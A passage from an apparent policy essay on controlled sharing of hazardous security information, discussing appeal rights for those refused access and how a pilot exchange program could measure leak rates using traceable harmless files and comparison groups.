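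Published criteria do not help people who fail them through no fault of their own. A trustworthy researcher at a Chinese security company cannot change the reporting law that led Microsoft to limit the company's access. An unfair refusal does more harm the longer the restriction lasts. Someone wrongly refused membership in Openwall hears of a flaw at most two weeks after members do, while a scientist wrongly refused a biological dataset might lose a career's worth of work. Long restrictions therefore need stronger rights of appeal than short ones.

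### What a pilot should measure

A pilot could not directly measure a yearly leak rate of 0.1%. If people hold a secret for a total of n person-years and nobody leaks it, the true yearly rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A year without leaks among all 680 people would rule out only rates above about 0.44%. For 18 visitors, the limit would be about 17%, and it would take about 30 years without a leak to lower it to about 0.55%, which is still five and a half times the assumed rate.

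The pilot should instead use harmless secrets that people are more likely to let slip. Each holder could receive a slightly different version of a file, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. People would probably guard such a file less carefully than a real hazard, so the measured leak rate would be too high, but comparing visitors with home staff would still be informative.

The organisers should also test whether visitors can use the safety method unaided some months later, and measure how long each group takes to install a defence. They would need to record contacts outside the schedule, harmless information that people withheld out of caution, and how long applicants waited for a decision. Asking an independent team to look for the same result would help estimate how quickly outsiders might find it. Some groups should receive only a written bulletin. If their defences are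 as good as those of the groups that exchanged visitors, the organisation can stop the visits, so that fewer people hold the dangerous information.
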